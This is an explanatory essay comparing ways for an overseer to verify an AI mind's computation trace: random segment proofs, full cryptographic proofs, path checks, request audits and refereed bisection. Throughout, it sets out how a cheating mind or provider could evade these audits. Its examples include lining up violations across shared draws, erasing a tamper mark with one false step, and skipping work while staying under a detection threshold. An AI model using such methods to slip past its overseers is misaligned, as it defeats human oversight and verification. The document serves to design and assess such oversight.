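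Suppose the provider cheats on every request, leaving one bad segment in each. If the auditor ran twelve separate audits and sampled two segments in each, it would have a 42% chance of catching at least one bad segment. In the shared trace, the provider can cheat at the same point in all twelve computations, which leaves only one bad segment and lowers the chance to 2/45, or 4.4%. If the provider cheated at twelve different points instead, the shared trace would have twelve bad segments and the chance would be 47%. A shared draw is weak mainly because the provider can line up its violations. Lim and Yong warn against multiplying the number of requests in a batch by the catch probability for one request, because this counts a single draw many times.

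An overseer could make the same mistake without batching any proofs. Suppose it supervises 100 minds, draws one random list of 864 seconds each day, and checks those seconds in every mind's trace. If the minds agree to break the rule during the same second, there is a 99% chance that all of them escape. With a separate list for each mind, the overseer would catch at least one of them 63% of the time. Under either method it would catch an average of one mind per day, but with a shared list it would usually catch none and occasionally catch all 100.

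### How long should a segment be?

The overseer also chooses how long each segment of the trace is. Shorter segments take less compute to prove because each proof covers less computation. They also divide a long violation into more bad segments. The next table shows what is needed to catch a one-minute violation with 95% probability, assuming that the violation starts exactly at a segment boundary and affects every segment within that minute.

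| Segment length | Segments in a day | Bad segments | Sample needed | Computation proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 1 | 1,368 | 22 h 48 min |
| 1 second | 86,400 | 60 | 4,207 | 1 h 10 min |
| 0.1 second | 864,000 | 600 | 4,302 | 7 min 10 s |

With one-minute segments, the violation fits into a single segment, so the overseer has to prove 95% of the day's computation. Shortening the segments to one second reduces the amount it must prove by a factor of nearly 20. Shortening them further barely changes the number of samples needed, because the violation still takes up 1/1,440 of the day, but each sample covers less computation, so the total amount to prove keeps falling.

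These savings disappear if only one segment is bad. A false transition can fit inside even a tenth of a second, and the chance of catching it equals the share of segments that the overseer samples. The sample of 4,302 tenth-of-a-second segments would catch it 0.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the sample of 4,207 one-second segments. Shortening the segments without adding proofs therefore reduces the computation needed for the audit but makes it worse at catching a single false step. If the overseer adds enough proofs to cover as much computation as before, it is as likely to catch a single bad segment as it was with longer segments, and more likely to catch longer violations.

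Shorter segments also require more commitments, but the larger hash tree adds little work. Going from 86,401 saved states to 864,001 lengthens the path between a state and the root from 17 hashes to 20. Tadi and colleagues built a tree over 1,000 hashes in 0.58 milliseconds, and at that rate the larger tree would take about half a second.

Hashing the states takes far more computing time. Tadi and colleagues hashed about 50 megabytes in about 50 milliseconds, roughly a gigabyte per second. If a mind's state takes up one gigabyte, hashing it once a second would keep a similar processor busy almost all the time, and ten times a second would take about ten processors. The mind can reduce this work by keeping a hash tree over its memory and rehashing only the parts that changed since the last boundary. If the mind keeps every state, storage also grows with the number of boundaries.

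Each proof also has to link the segment's start and end states to the sealed tree, and this work doesn't shrink with the segment. Once it exceeds the work of proving the computation in between, cutting the segments further saves little. The best length therefore depends on how much memory changes between boundaries and on how long the violations that worry the overseer last. Segments should at least be shorter than those violations, since a violation that fits into one segment is as hard to catch as a single false step.

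## Why do full proofs catch a single false step when samples miss it?

### Searching by halves

An overseer worried about a single false step could try to narrow in on it instead of picking segments blindly. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Guy Rothblum, 2026) describes a simple protocol that tries to do this. A prover claims that a computation of T steps ends in a certain state. It sends the verifier the state halfway through, and the verifier picks the first or second half at random. The prover then sends the state at the midpoint of that half, the verifier picks again, and this continues until one step remains, which the verifier runs itself. A computation of a million steps needs only 20 rounds, and an honest prover does little more than run the program.

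Suppose the program starts with 1 and doubles it eight times, so T = 8 and the correct result is 256. A cheater wants the verifier to accept 288. It doubles correctly up to 8, writes 18 instead of 16, and doubles correctly from there. Its trace is 1, 2, 4, 8, 18, 36, 72, 144, 288. Five of the nine states are wrong, but only one of the eight transitions is false, the one from 8 to 18.

The table shows the only sequence of choices that exposes the cheater.

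| Round | Claim to test | Midpoint sent | True half | False half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 becomes 288 in eight steps | 18 | 18 becomes 288 in four | 1 becomes 18 in four |
| 2 | 1 becomes 18 in four steps | 4 | 1 becomes 4 in two | 4 becomes 18 in two |
| 3 | 4 becomes 18 in two steps | 8 | 4 becomes 8 in one | 8 becomes 18 in one |

To catch one false step among eight by repeatedly picking half of the remaining steps at random, the verifier has to pick the half containing the false step three times in a row, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. If it ever picks the other half, the remaining claim is true and the cheater can answer every later question honestly. This is just a slower way of checking one random step, so for a computation of T steps, the probability of catching a single false step is 1/T.

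Repeating the protocol isn't worthwhile here, because the verifier would need 23 repeats to catch this cheater with 95% probability and could instead rerun the whole program in eight steps. A verifier that knew the true midpoint could always pick the false half, but it would have to run half the computation to get that midpoint.

### Merging two claims instead of choosing one

Setty and colleagues argued in 2011 that a computer that alters one key bit in the middle of a computation will probably pass a spot check unless the check covers nearly everything, in which case the checker might as well run the computation itself. A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is an encoded transcript of the computation that a verifier can test in a few random places. With a PCP, they wrote, the verifier will very probably detect any error in the answer, "even in a single bit!" The verifier checks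 at random in both cases, so the difference must come from what it checks.

In the doubling example, the verifier holds two claims after the first round: that 1 becomes 18 in four steps, and that 18 becomes 288 in four steps. Instead of dropping one, it can pick a random number, say 3, multiply the second claim by it and add the two together. The merged claim is that 1 + 3 × 18 = 55 becomes 18 + 3 × 288 = 882 in four steps. This is still false, since 55 becomes 880, and the verifier now has half as many steps to check. After merging again in each of the next two rounds, it has a false claim about a single doubling, which it can check itself.

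The cheater could make both halves false and hope the errors cancel. But only one multiplier makes them cancel, and the cheater has to send the midpoint before it learns the multiplier. If the verifier chooses the multiplier from a very large range, the cheater has almost no chance.

Merging works here because doubling a sum gives the same result as doubling its parts and adding them. Most programs don't have this property, so practical proof systems first rewrite the computation as equations that a verifier can merge. *A hybrid architecture for interactive verifiable computation* (Vu, Setty et al., 2013) describes one such system. The prover writes the computation as a layered network of additions and multiplications. The two parties turn a claim about the output into a claim about the previous layer, and repeat this until they reach the input, which the verifier has. At each layer, a false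 claim leads to another false claim with high probability, whereas in the halving protocol it becomes true half the time.

Vu and colleagues also show that the cheater's chance of escape is at most 7 times the number of layers, times the number of bits needed to number the operations in a layer, divided by the number of values the verifier can choose from. For a thousand layers of about a million operations each, and 2¹²⁸ possible values, the chance is less than one in 10³³.

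Rothblum repairs the halving protocol itself. In his version, the prover sends a table of intermediate states, and each round cuts the computation still in question by at least half, while a false claim almost certainly stays false. The result is theoretical, and the amount of data the parties exchange grows with the size of a state. A mind with gigabytes of memory would have to send many gigabytes, and the overseer would also see the states.

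### Spreading one error over the whole record

Many full proofs use an *error-correcting code*, which adds redundant data to a record so that a reader can recover the original after some damage. Such codes are useful for checking computations because the encodings of two different records differ in many places. The prover encodes the trace before committing to it.

A common choice is the Reed–Solomon code, which treats the record as values of a polynomial. Suppose the honest record is 1, 2, 4, the result of two doublings. The polynomial (x² + x + 2)/2 has these values at x = 0, 1 and 2. The prover encodes the record by evaluating the polynomial at every whole number from 0 to 16, using arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17.

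A forger changes the last number from 4 to 5. The old formula no longer fits, and the one that does is x² + 1. The two encoded records are:

- Honest: **1, 2**, 4, 7, 11, 16, 5, 12, 3, 12, 5, 16, 11, 7, 4, 2, 1
- Forged: **1, 2**, 5, 10, 0, 9, 3, 16, 14, 14, 16, 3, 9, 0, 10, 5, 2

The forger changed one number out of three, but the encoded records differ in 15 positions out of 17. Both formulas are polynomials of degree 2, meaning that their highest power is x². Subtracting one from the other leaves a polynomial of degree at most 2, which is zero in at most two places unless it is zero everywhere. In general, two different polynomials of degree *d* or less agree in at most *d* places. A record of a million numbers needs a polynomial of degree at most 999,999. If the prover extends it to four million positions, the encodings of any two different records agree in fewer than a quarter of those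 positions.

### Encoding the rule as well

The verifier doesn't have the honest list, so it can't compare the two. A forger can also encode a false trace correctly. The prover therefore has to show, again using polynomials, that the encoded trace obeys the program's rules.

Call the encoded record P, so that P(0), P(1) and P(2) are the three original numbers. The program doubles at each step, so P(x + 1) − 2P(x) must be zero at x = 0 and at x = 1. A polynomial that is zero at both of these places is a multiple of x(x − 1). An honest prover can therefore find a number *h* for which

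P(x + 1) − 2P(x) = h · x(x − 1)

at every position. For the honest record, *h* is 8. The prover commits to the encoded record and to *h*, and the verifier then tests the equation at a random position. At position 5, for example, the honest record has 16, followed by 5. The left side is 5 − 2 × 16 = −27, which is 7 modulo 17. The right side is 8 × 5 × 4 = 160, which is also 7.

No value of *h* works for the forged record, because the step from 2 to 5 breaks the doubling rule. Whatever value the forger commits to, the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most 2, so they agree at no more than two of the 17 positions. If the forger also claims that *h* is 8, the two sides agree only at positions 0 and 3. At position 5, the verifier sees that the left side is 3 − 2 × 9 = −15, which is 2 modulo 17, while the right side is 7.

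One random check therefore catches the false step at least 15 times out of 17. Running one of the record's two steps, chosen at random, would catch it half the time. The gap widens as the computation grows. If one step in a million is false, running a randomly chosen step finds it one time in a million. But if the record is encoded at four times its length, one random check of the encoding still finds it about three times in four, and twenty checks would miss it less than once in a trillion.

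Walfish and Blumberg explain the same method for general programs, using the gates of a circuit. For instance, the output of an AND gate should equal the product of its two inputs, so output − input₁ × input₂ must be zero. The prover combines all these conditions into one polynomial that is zero everywhere only if every gate worked correctly. For longer computations, *h* is usually also a polynomial, and the prover must encode and commit to it along with the record.

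A cheater could also commit to numbers that don't come from any low-degree polynomial, filling in each position with whatever would pass the test there. Walfish and Blumberg give the simplest case, in which a prover that merely had to list the values that ought to be zero could send a list of zeros. The verifier therefore also needs a *low-degree test*. In *STARKs, Part II*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes this as proving that at least the great majority of a large set of points lie on the same low-degree polynomial. A few altered positions can go undetected, but the record that the other positions encode still has to satisfy the rule.

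FRI, a widely used low-degree test, splits a claim into two claims of half the size and then merges them with random weights from the verifier, as described in the online tutorial *Anatomy of a STARK*. The prover and verifier repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough to check directly. FRI has the same structure as the halving protocol, except that the verifier never discards half of the claim.

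### From the PCP theorem to hash-based proofs

The theory behind these proofs began with the problem of checking other people's computers. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy described how one reliable PC could monitor a group of supercomputers with unreliable software and untested hardware. Walfish and Blumberg count this paper among those that led to the PCP theorem of the 1990s. The theorem guarantees that a prover can encode a correct computation so that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the computation is. Later work reduced that number to three. Repeating the test gives the verifier more certainty.

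Under the theorem, the encoded proof can be vastly longer than the transcript, so receiving all of it would be more work for the verifier than rerunning the program. Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 by leaving the proof with the prover. The prover builds a hash tree over the encoded proof and sends the root to the verifier. The verifier then picks random positions, and the prover opens only those. A spot-check audit follows the same sequence of commitment, random challenge and opening, but its hash tree covers the unencoded trace, where one false step affects only one segment.

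Kilian's method assumes that nobody can find two pieces of data with the same hash. Rothblum notes that, under this assumption, the verifier's work and the amount of data sent grow only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the computation's length. Silvio Micali's 1994 proofs removed the need for back-and-forth messages. None of this was usable at the time. Walfish and Blumberg estimate that generating and checking proofs taken directly from the theorem would have taken thousands of years.

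Today's hash-based proofs, often called STARKs, keep Kilian's design but use far more efficient encodings. The prover arranges the trace in columns of numbers, turns each column into a polynomial, evaluates it at a larger set of points and puts the results in a hash tree. As *Anatomy of a STARK* explains, the verifier holds only the root and the leaves it requests. Because the verifier sees those leaves, a proof that must also keep the data private needs extra precautions. RISC Zero's *STARK by Hand*, a small worked example from a proof-software company, evaluates the polynomials at shifted positions so that none of the original trace values appears in the tree. It also adds random padding so that nobody can reconstruct the trace from the opened leaves.

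In proof systems that aren't hash-based, the prover commits to its answers in a different way, or the verifier encrypts its questions so that the prover can't tell which places the verifier is testing.

The prover's extra work starts with rewriting the program as polynomial equations. Comparing two numbers takes an ordinary processor one instruction, but it can take many equations. The prover then computes the extended record, which may be several times as long as the trace, and hashes all of it. It also has to compute the polynomials that show the rule holds and run the low-degree test. Setty and colleagues point out that Kilian's method reduces only the verifier's work, because the prover still has to compute the whole proof and build the hash tree.

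Each extended value depends on the entire record, which is why changing one number in the small example altered nearly every position. This dependence exposes a single false step, but it also means that the prover has to process every step and can't save work by encoding only the parts that the verifier will read.

### Data availability sampling

Data availability sampling lets blockchain users check that a publisher has released all its data. It uses the encoding without the equations that check a computation, so it takes much less work than a full proof but can't show that a computation was done correctly.

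*PANDAS* (2025), a proposal for distributing such data quickly, gives an example with 32 megabytes in a grid of 256 × 256 cells. Without encoding, a dishonest publisher can make some of the data unavailable by hiding just one of the 65,536 cells, and a user who requests 73 random cells has about a 0.1% chance of noticing. The publisher therefore has to extend the grid to 512 × 512 cells with a Reed–Solomon code in both directions. Users can then rebuild the data unless at least 257 × 257 cells, about a quarter of the grid, are missing. With the same 73 requests, a user has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to notice a gap this large.

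The publisher can still hide a single cell, but anyone can reconstruct it. The encoding raises the smallest harmful violation from one cell to 66,049 cells, and random samples are good at finding violations of that size.

The blockchain Ethereum uses a simpler version called PeerDAS. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) presented it as the main feature of the Fusaka upgrade, which took effect on December 3, 2025. Fusaka was still the latest upgrade on the main network in late November 2026, when The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that developers had not set a date for its successor on that network. PeerDAS serves *rollups*, services that process transactions away from the main chain and post their data to it in packages called blobs. Before Fusaka, every full node, a computer that keeps its own copy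 of the chain, had to store every blob. Nixo and Havel's *Fusaka* says each node now holds an eighth of the data, which in theory lets the network carry eight times as much.

PeerDAS extends each blob in one direction only, into 128 parts. Consensys' *PeerDAS*, a guide for people who run Ethereum software, states that any 64 of them are enough to rebuild the original, so a publisher must hide at least 65 to make a blob unrecoverable. Nodes that vote on new blocks collect at least eight parts, according to Nixo and Havel. If a node collects eight parts at random and the publisher hides 65, the node will miss the hidden parts about one time in 370. Out of 10,000 such nodes, about 27 would miss them on average, far too few to win a vote.

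This calculation assumes that a request for a piece reaches a node that would supply it. Tran, Truong and Le (2026), in *TCDA*, question that assumption for open networks, where an attacker can create any number of fake nodes. In their model, PeerDAS does not withstand an unlimited number of them. They have a reason to stress this weakness, since they propose a replacement that needs only a minimum number of honest nodes. But they are right that good sampling odds don't help if the attacker controls the route to the data.

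Even perfect sampling doesn't establish that the publisher encoded the data correctly. A publisher could fill the redundant cells with random numbers and answer every request, but nobody could then use those cells to rebuild a missing one. The forum post *STARK-proving low-degree-ness of a data availability root* discusses two remedies. Someone who downloads the data can publish evidence of the bad encoding, or the publisher can use a commitment that only a low-degree polynomial can satisfy. Ethereum takes the second approach.

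The sampling also doesn't check whether the recorded computation is correct. A rollup could post a record in which a customer with ten coins spends a thousand, and every node would still receive every piece it asked for. Nodes only notice pieces that fail to arrive, so they would miss the false step. Rollups need a separate mechanism to check the computation itself.

An overseer could use the same method to check that a mind has kept its trace. If the mind correctly encodes the trace before sealing it, a few dozen random requests would show that enough of the encoded record survives to rebuild the whole trace. But a mind that sent a forbidden file would still pass this check if it had faithfully stored the record of sending it.

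### Plain samples or full proofs

When only one segment is bad, checking a random sample reduces the chance of catching it by the same proportion as it reduces the proving work. If a single forbidden message would be a disaster, the overseer needs a full proof or something close to it.

The overseer could try to spread a violation over many segments with less computation than a full proof needs. Suppose the program permanently marks the state whenever it sends data to someone who isn't on the list, and the rule forbids the mark. A forbidden message at 9 a.m. then makes every segment for the rest of the day bad, and ten random samples would miss them all only about once in 18,000 times. But a mind that can falsify its record can erase the mark with one false transition, which leaves only one bad segment. The mark helps only against a mind that can break the rule but can't alter the saved states,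 perhaps because someone else runs the machine.

Plain samples are a better choice when a violation is worthwhile only if it is large, as when a provider skips work to save money.

A spot-check audit already combines sampling with proof. The cryptographic proof of a sampled segment will almost certainly catch even one false processor step in it, so nearly all of the overseer's risk comes from the segments it didn't sample.

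## How much work does sampling save?

A spot-check audit adds three kinds of work to a computation. The mind has to seal the whole trace, prove the anchors and the sampled segments, and either store its states or recompute the ones it didn't keep. If running the computation once counts as one unit of work, then:

extra work = H + P × (a + s)/N + R

H is the work of recording and sealing the trace, P is the work of a full proof, *a* is the number of anchors, and R is the recomputation. The formula assumes that every segment takes equally long to prove, and that proving one takes 1/N of the work of a full proof.

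Suppose a full proof takes 80 times as much work as running the program. The overseer draws 864 of the 86,400 one-second segments in a day and also checks two anchors. The proofs take 80 × 866/86,400, or about 0.8, times as much work as the run. If the mind runs for a day on one machine, the proofs take another 19 hours of machine time, plus the time for sealing. A full proof would take 80 days of machine time.

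Proving another 1% of the segments takes as much work as 0.8 of a run and raises the chance of catching a single bad segment by one percentage point. For a 95% chance of catching a violation, the proving work equals about 0.4 of a run if ten minutes of segments are bad, 3.9 runs if one minute is bad, and 76 runs if one second is bad. Sampling therefore cuts the proving work by a factor of 200 for the ten-minute violation but by only 5% for the one-second violation.

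### Sealing and storage

The mind has to record and hash every boundary no matter how few segments the overseer draws, so a smaller sample doesn't reduce H. Song measured how much the recording slows language models, which read and write text in *tokens* (words or parts of words). An early version of his system, FlashProve-Next, stopped the graphics processor at every step to copy data out, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B produced 53% to 85% fewer tokens per second. A later version copied the data without stopping the processor. Throughput on the larger Qwen3-4B fell by 1% to 13%, most when the model handled several long texts at once.

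A system that loses 13% of its throughput needs about 15% more work for the same output. On these figures, H is between 0.01 and 0.15, and the 1% audit takes between 0.81 and 0.95 of the work of a run. Hashing adds more work, because FlashProve-Next builds its commitment in the background after the response ends.

A mind that saves its state once per minute instead of once per second needs much less storage, but to prove a sampled second it must rerun the program from the start of that minute. If the audit samples 1% of seconds, the mind must rerun an average of about 15 seconds per minute, which adds about a quarter of a run to the audit's computation.

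Even a model that saves its values at every boundary will probably have to recompute what happened between them. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a full-proof system for language models and estimates that the detailed trace of one 16,384-token text contains about 600 billion numbers. These are too many to fit in the memory of the graphics processor or its host computer, so the prover works through the model layer by layer and recomputes values it would otherwise have to store.

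### The cost of a full proof

The figure of 80 is close to Song's figure for FlashProve, an open-source system from the AI company Anthropic. Song reports that FlashProve's proving time per graphics processor is 71 to 93 times the prefill time of the same kind of processor in a group of eight Nvidia H100s. Prefill is the stage in which a model processes existing text, many tokens at once. Models use the hardware less efficiently when they write new tokens one at a time, so the ratio of proving time to generation time would probably be lower. FlashProve's technical report has not been peer reviewed.

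Solberg reports that FlashProve, on a single H100, proves Llama 4 Maverick at about 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each. By default, each proof checks only one output token, the one the model ranks highest after reading the text. A longer answer needs either more proofs or an optional mode that checks every token by a looser standard.

Solberg's own system took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B on one graphics processor. Across the tests, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Part of the difference from FlashProve may be because Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge and are compared with purpose-built software that runs the model in whole-number arithmetic, rather than with ordinary serving software.

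Other estimates are much higher. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the usual overhead of full proofs at 1,000 times or more. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes proofs of language models as thousands of times slower than plain inference, citing systems from 2024 and 2025. Newer systems are faster, but these ratios also depend on the inference speed used as the baseline. On one graphics card, Song's test model produced 356 tokens per second for a single request and 8,468 for 32 requests at once. A proof 100 times slower than inference at the single-request speed would be about 2,400 times slower than inference at the 32-request speed.

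Some published ratios don't match their own timings. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article by the IT firm noze, discusses a 2026 paper that claims a slowdown of around 1,000 times, but the paper's two timings, 0.6 and 0.008 seconds, differ by a factor of 75. The article also covers Attestable, a startup that claims to prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. Attestable calls these alpha results, and as of August 2026 outsiders had no way to rerun them.

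Language models are unusually well suited to proof systems because they spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and cryptographers have built specialised methods for proving that operation. For general programs, Ron Rothblum, in a post for the proof-software company Succinct, cites an estimate that proving a run takes ten thousand to a million times the work of the run itself. At ten thousand, proving a 1% sample would take as much work as running the whole program 100 times. To keep the work of proving within that of one full run, the overseer could check only eight seconds of the day, including the two anchors. Whether a spot-check audit of a mind is practical therefore depends heavily on how the mind's program is built.

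### How much time sampling saved in tests

Lim and Yong measured the saving by proving different numbers of segments from the same TinyLlama trace. The times in the table include sealing all the boundaries. The fourth column shows how long each setting would have taken if every sampled segment had taken the average time, and the last column shows the chance of catching one bad segment that isn't an anchor.

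| Segments proved, of 47 | Seconds | Share of full time | Seconds at the average rate | Catch probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (anchors only) | 62.5 | 5% | 62.5 | 0% |
| 4 | 159.1 | 13% | 115.5 | 4.4% |
| 7 | 276.8 | 22% | 195.1 | 11.1% |
| 12 | 324.7 | 26% | 327.7 | 22.2% |
| 47 | 1,256.1 | 100% | 1,256.1 | 100% |

Proving seven of the 47 segments (15%) took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them. The chance of catching a single bad segment was only 11%, because two of the seven were anchors and didn't add to the random sample.

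Some of the extra time is fixed, since sealing the trace and proving the anchors took 62.5 seconds before the verifier sampled anything. The rest comes from differences between segments. The five sampled segments in the seven-segment test took about 43 seconds each, compared with an average of 27 for all 45 non-anchor segments. In the twelve-segment test, the ten sampled segments took almost exactly the average time. Lim and Yong ran each setting only once, so an unlucky draw could easily explain the difference.

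Some segments take longer to prove because they contain more weights, the values set during training. Proving time in this system depends mostly on the number of weights rather than the length of the text. When Lim and Yong doubled the maximum length from 8 tokens to 16, proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds.

Each proof can also have a fixed overhead. Wang proved one part of a language-model layer at three widths, and the proving time rose only from 4.8 to 5.4 seconds as the width quadrupled from 64 to 256. Most of the work went into a lookup table whose size didn't depend on the width. If proofs of trace segments had a similar overhead, proving a segment a quarter as long would take far more than a quarter of the time. The cost model's assumption that each segment takes 1/N of the work would then be too optimistic.

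The table also leaves out work that sampling doesn't reduce. Lim and Yong spent 20.6 seconds loading and preparing the model, 353.2 committing to its weights and 88.2 generating the trace. The first two steps are needed only once per model version, but every new request needs a trace. With trace generation included, the seven-segment audit takes 27% as long as the full proof. With all three steps included, as for a model that serves only one request, it takes 43%.

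On the much larger Llama-2-70B, generating the trace took 48,706 seconds, or about 13.5 hours. Sealing the trace and proving five of its 163 segments took another 1,259 seconds, which added less than 3%. That percentage understates how much the proofs add, because the model ran on a single processor thread in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof system requires, and an ordinary server would have run it far faster. Lim and Yong didn't try to prove all 163 segments, so the test doesn't show how much time sampling saved at this size.

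### Checking random paths

Other designs reduce the work further by assuming more about the cheater. Anchuri and colleagues use no cryptographic proofs of the arithmetic. A neural network calculates layers of numbers, called activations, each from a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer. The provider commits to all the activations with a hash tree. The client picks one number in the output at random, asks for the activations that feed into it, and recalculates it with the genuine weights. It then picks one of those activations at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the input.

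Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated activations, but found that discrepancies usually appeared only in late layers, so a random check in an early layer would often pass. A path from output to input always includes the late layers and ends at the real input, which the provider can't change.

Anchuri and colleagues report proving times of milliseconds, compared with minutes for full proofs. Their method is fast because the provider only hashes numbers it has already computed and reveals a few of them. However, the client sees the activations it checks, so the method isn't zero-knowledge.

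The test relies on *trace separation*, the assumption that two models with very different outputs also have very different activations. Under this assumption, if a provider secretly uses another model, its activations fail the check along most paths. In Anchuri and colleagues' experiments, the test never failed to distinguish models that behaved very differently. They also tried to forge traces in several ways, such as adjusting the activations step by step until they fitted the desired output, and the test detected every attempt. But they tried only a few attacks, and a better one might succeed.

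Even if trace separation holds, it doesn't help catch a small change. Suppose a cheater alters one activation in a layer of 4,000 and computes everything after it correctly. Only a path through that activation would expose the change, and a client equally likely to visit every activation in the layer would find it about once in 4,000 attempts. So the method could show that a provider used the wrong model, but probably not that a mind falsified one step.

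TensorCommitments, a 2026 design by Baser and colleagues, also combines lightweight commitments with partial checks. Lim and Yong point out that in both this design and their own system, a committed trace can still contain false computation outside the part the verifier checks.

### Auditing random requests

A provider that answers many requests can prove a few of them in full instead of proving a few segments of each. IMMACULATE, a 2026 system by Guo and colleagues, audits selected requests this way, on the assumption that a dishonest provider cheats on many requests.

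Suppose a provider answers 10,000 requests and an auditor demands full proofs for a random 100. If a full proof takes 80 times the work of answering a request, the proofs take 0.8 times as much work as answering all the requests, the same as proving 1% of the segments in every request. If the provider used a cheaper model for 300 of the requests, the auditor would catch it about 95% of the time. If it did so for only one request, the auditor would catch it 1% of the time. Sampling segments from every request would be much more effective here, because a different model makes nearly every segment bad, so a single sampled segment would probably reveal it.

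Auditing whole requests can save more time, however, than sampling segments from every request. In Lim and Yong's TinyLlama test, sealing the trace and proving the anchors alone took 5% of the time of a full proof. Sampling segments from every request could never take less than this, while auditing only selected requests can reduce the total to 1% or 0.1%. A mind's day isn't divided into separate requests. An overseer could choose whole hours to prove, but a violation lasting many minutes could then fall entirely within one unchecked hour.

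### Accepting violations below a threshold

FlashProve-Next, which Song describes in a single-author preprint from November 2026, is not designed to catch violations below a public threshold. The provider fixes in advance the amount of computation each block counts for, and the system samples blocks in proportion to that amount. If bad blocks account for half of the total, about half of the samples land on them. Lowering the threshold from the default of one half to one tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as long.

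A threshold works only if cheating makes a large share of the computation count as bad. In one of Song's tests, a provider skipped every other layer, saved 38% of the computation and filled the gaps with zeros. Later operations on those zeros were trivially correct, so only about 0.01% of the total compute counted as bad. Song then changed the accounting so that a block also counts as bad if any of the few steps that feed into it contains an error. He gives the corrected share as 98.7% in one place and 38% in another, and only the higher figure is above the default threshold.

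A more elaborate version of this trick would still pass. Song estimates that a provider could skip 92% of the processing of earlier text in an 80-layer model while only about 4% of the computation counted as bad. He classes this as an exotic attack, which the system does not aim to catch. FlashProve-Next therefore assumes that the provider cheats on a large scale and uses familiar methods, such as a smaller model or less precise arithmetic.

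The proofs still take much more work than running the model. In an early test, a 315-sample proof for a 152-token exchange with Qwen3-0.6B took 3,878 seconds, about 1,009 times as long as the run itself. A later version used 153 samples and a more powerful graphics card, and took about 103 times as long as the run. FlashProve covers all of a model's computation at a similar ratio, but its baseline is a busy server rather than a single request. FlashProve-Next needs so much work partly because it hides from the verifier which blocks it checks. Each sampled attention step, in which the model uses earlier text, must leave room for every position the step might have read. Song proposes proving only 1% of responses, which would reduce the average proving work to about one model run per response.

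### Rerunning the computation

An overseer that can see the mind's data doesn't need proofs, because it can rerun the computation. If a full proof takes 80 times as much compute as the day's original run, proving 1% of the segments takes 0.8 of a run, while rerunning them takes 0.01. Rerunning every segment takes one run, only slightly more than proving 1%, and exposes every false transition and rule violation in the record. Proving more than 1.25% of the segments takes more compute than rerunning the whole day.

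To do this, the overseer needs the program, the states, the inputs and suitable hardware, and the program must give the same result every time. Song notes that customers of a commercial language model usually lack most of these because the provider keeps the weights and any hidden instructions secret. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a compromise in which machines cut off from all networks examine random samples of committed records. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option, in case they mature and become the better choice.

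### Two rivals and a referee

In *refereed delegation*, two parties run the same program and a referee settles any disagreement. The referee assumes that at least one party is honest but doesn't know which. It finds their first disagreement by *bisection*, repeatedly halving the disputed stretch of the computation.

The halving protocol in the previous section failed because the verifier had to guess which half contained the false step. If an honest rival runs the same program, a referee can find that step by comparing the two parties' states. In the doubling example, where the cheater wrote 18 instead of 16, the referee first asks both parties for their state after four of the eight steps. They answer 16 and 18, so they first disagree somewhere in the first half. Both have 4 after two steps, so the first disagreement must be in the third or fourth step. Both have 8 after three steps, so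 it is in the fourth. The referee then doubles 8 itself, gets 16 and knows who cheated.

For a day divided into 86,400 one-second segments, the referee needs at most 17 rounds of questions to find the disputed segment, then reruns only that second. Until they reach it, the parties can exchange hashes instead of full states. If the record accurately shows a rule violation, an honest rival can point the referee to the segment where it happened. In either case, one bad segment is enough to catch the cheater. The extra work is one more run of the computation, plus the hashing.

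Anchuri and colleagues include a refereed protocol for neural networks alongside their path test. The protocol uses bisection, and they note that Arbitrum and Optimism, two Ethereum rollups, settle disputes by the same basic method. Bisection checks the computation itself, which data availability sampling can't do.

Refereed delegation fails if both parties cheat in the same way, because no dispute arises. An honest party can also lose a dispute if the program gives slightly different results on different machines. Verde, a refereed system for machine learning, prevents these differences with a library of exactly reproducible operations. According to Song, the library slows inference on a single graphics processor by 58% to 98%. The rival also needs the program and all its inputs, so it could reconstruct everything the mind was thinking.

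### Comparing the methods

The table shows the extra work for each method as a multiple of the work needed to run the computation once. The value of 80 for a full proof is an assumption.

| Method | Extra work | What a pass establishes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | 80, or 41 to 93 in recent systems | Every step is correct | The proof system is sound |
| Proofs of a random 1% of segments | 0.8 plus sealing | The sampled segments are correct | Violations cover many segments |
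| Random paths, as in Anchuri and colleagues | Milliseconds of proving | The provider probably didn't use a very different model | Different models leave very different traces |
| Full proofs of a random 1% of requests | 0.8 | The selected requests are correct | The provider cheats on many requests |
| FlashProve-Next, by Song | About 103 per proved response, or 1 on average if the provider proves 1% | Bad work is probably below the threshold | The provider cheats on a large scale by familiar methods |
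| Overseer reruns everything | 1 | Every step is correct | The overseer may see the data, and results are reproducible |
| Refereed delegation | 1 plus hashing | The result is correct | One of the two parties is honest, and results are reproducible |

Proofs that took less computation would help an overseer that can't see the mind's data, but sampling would still miss small violations. If a full proof took as much computation as 8 runs instead of 80, the overseer could prove 10% of the segments with the same 0.8 of a run, but would still miss a single bad segment nine times out of ten.

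## What do spot checks on AI training records show?

Since 2021, researchers have been designing spot checks for AI training in which the verifier reruns part of the work instead of asking for a cryptographic proof.

A training record has much the same structure as a trace. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program takes a *batch* of examples and measures the model's error on them, called the *loss*. It then works out the *gradient*, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

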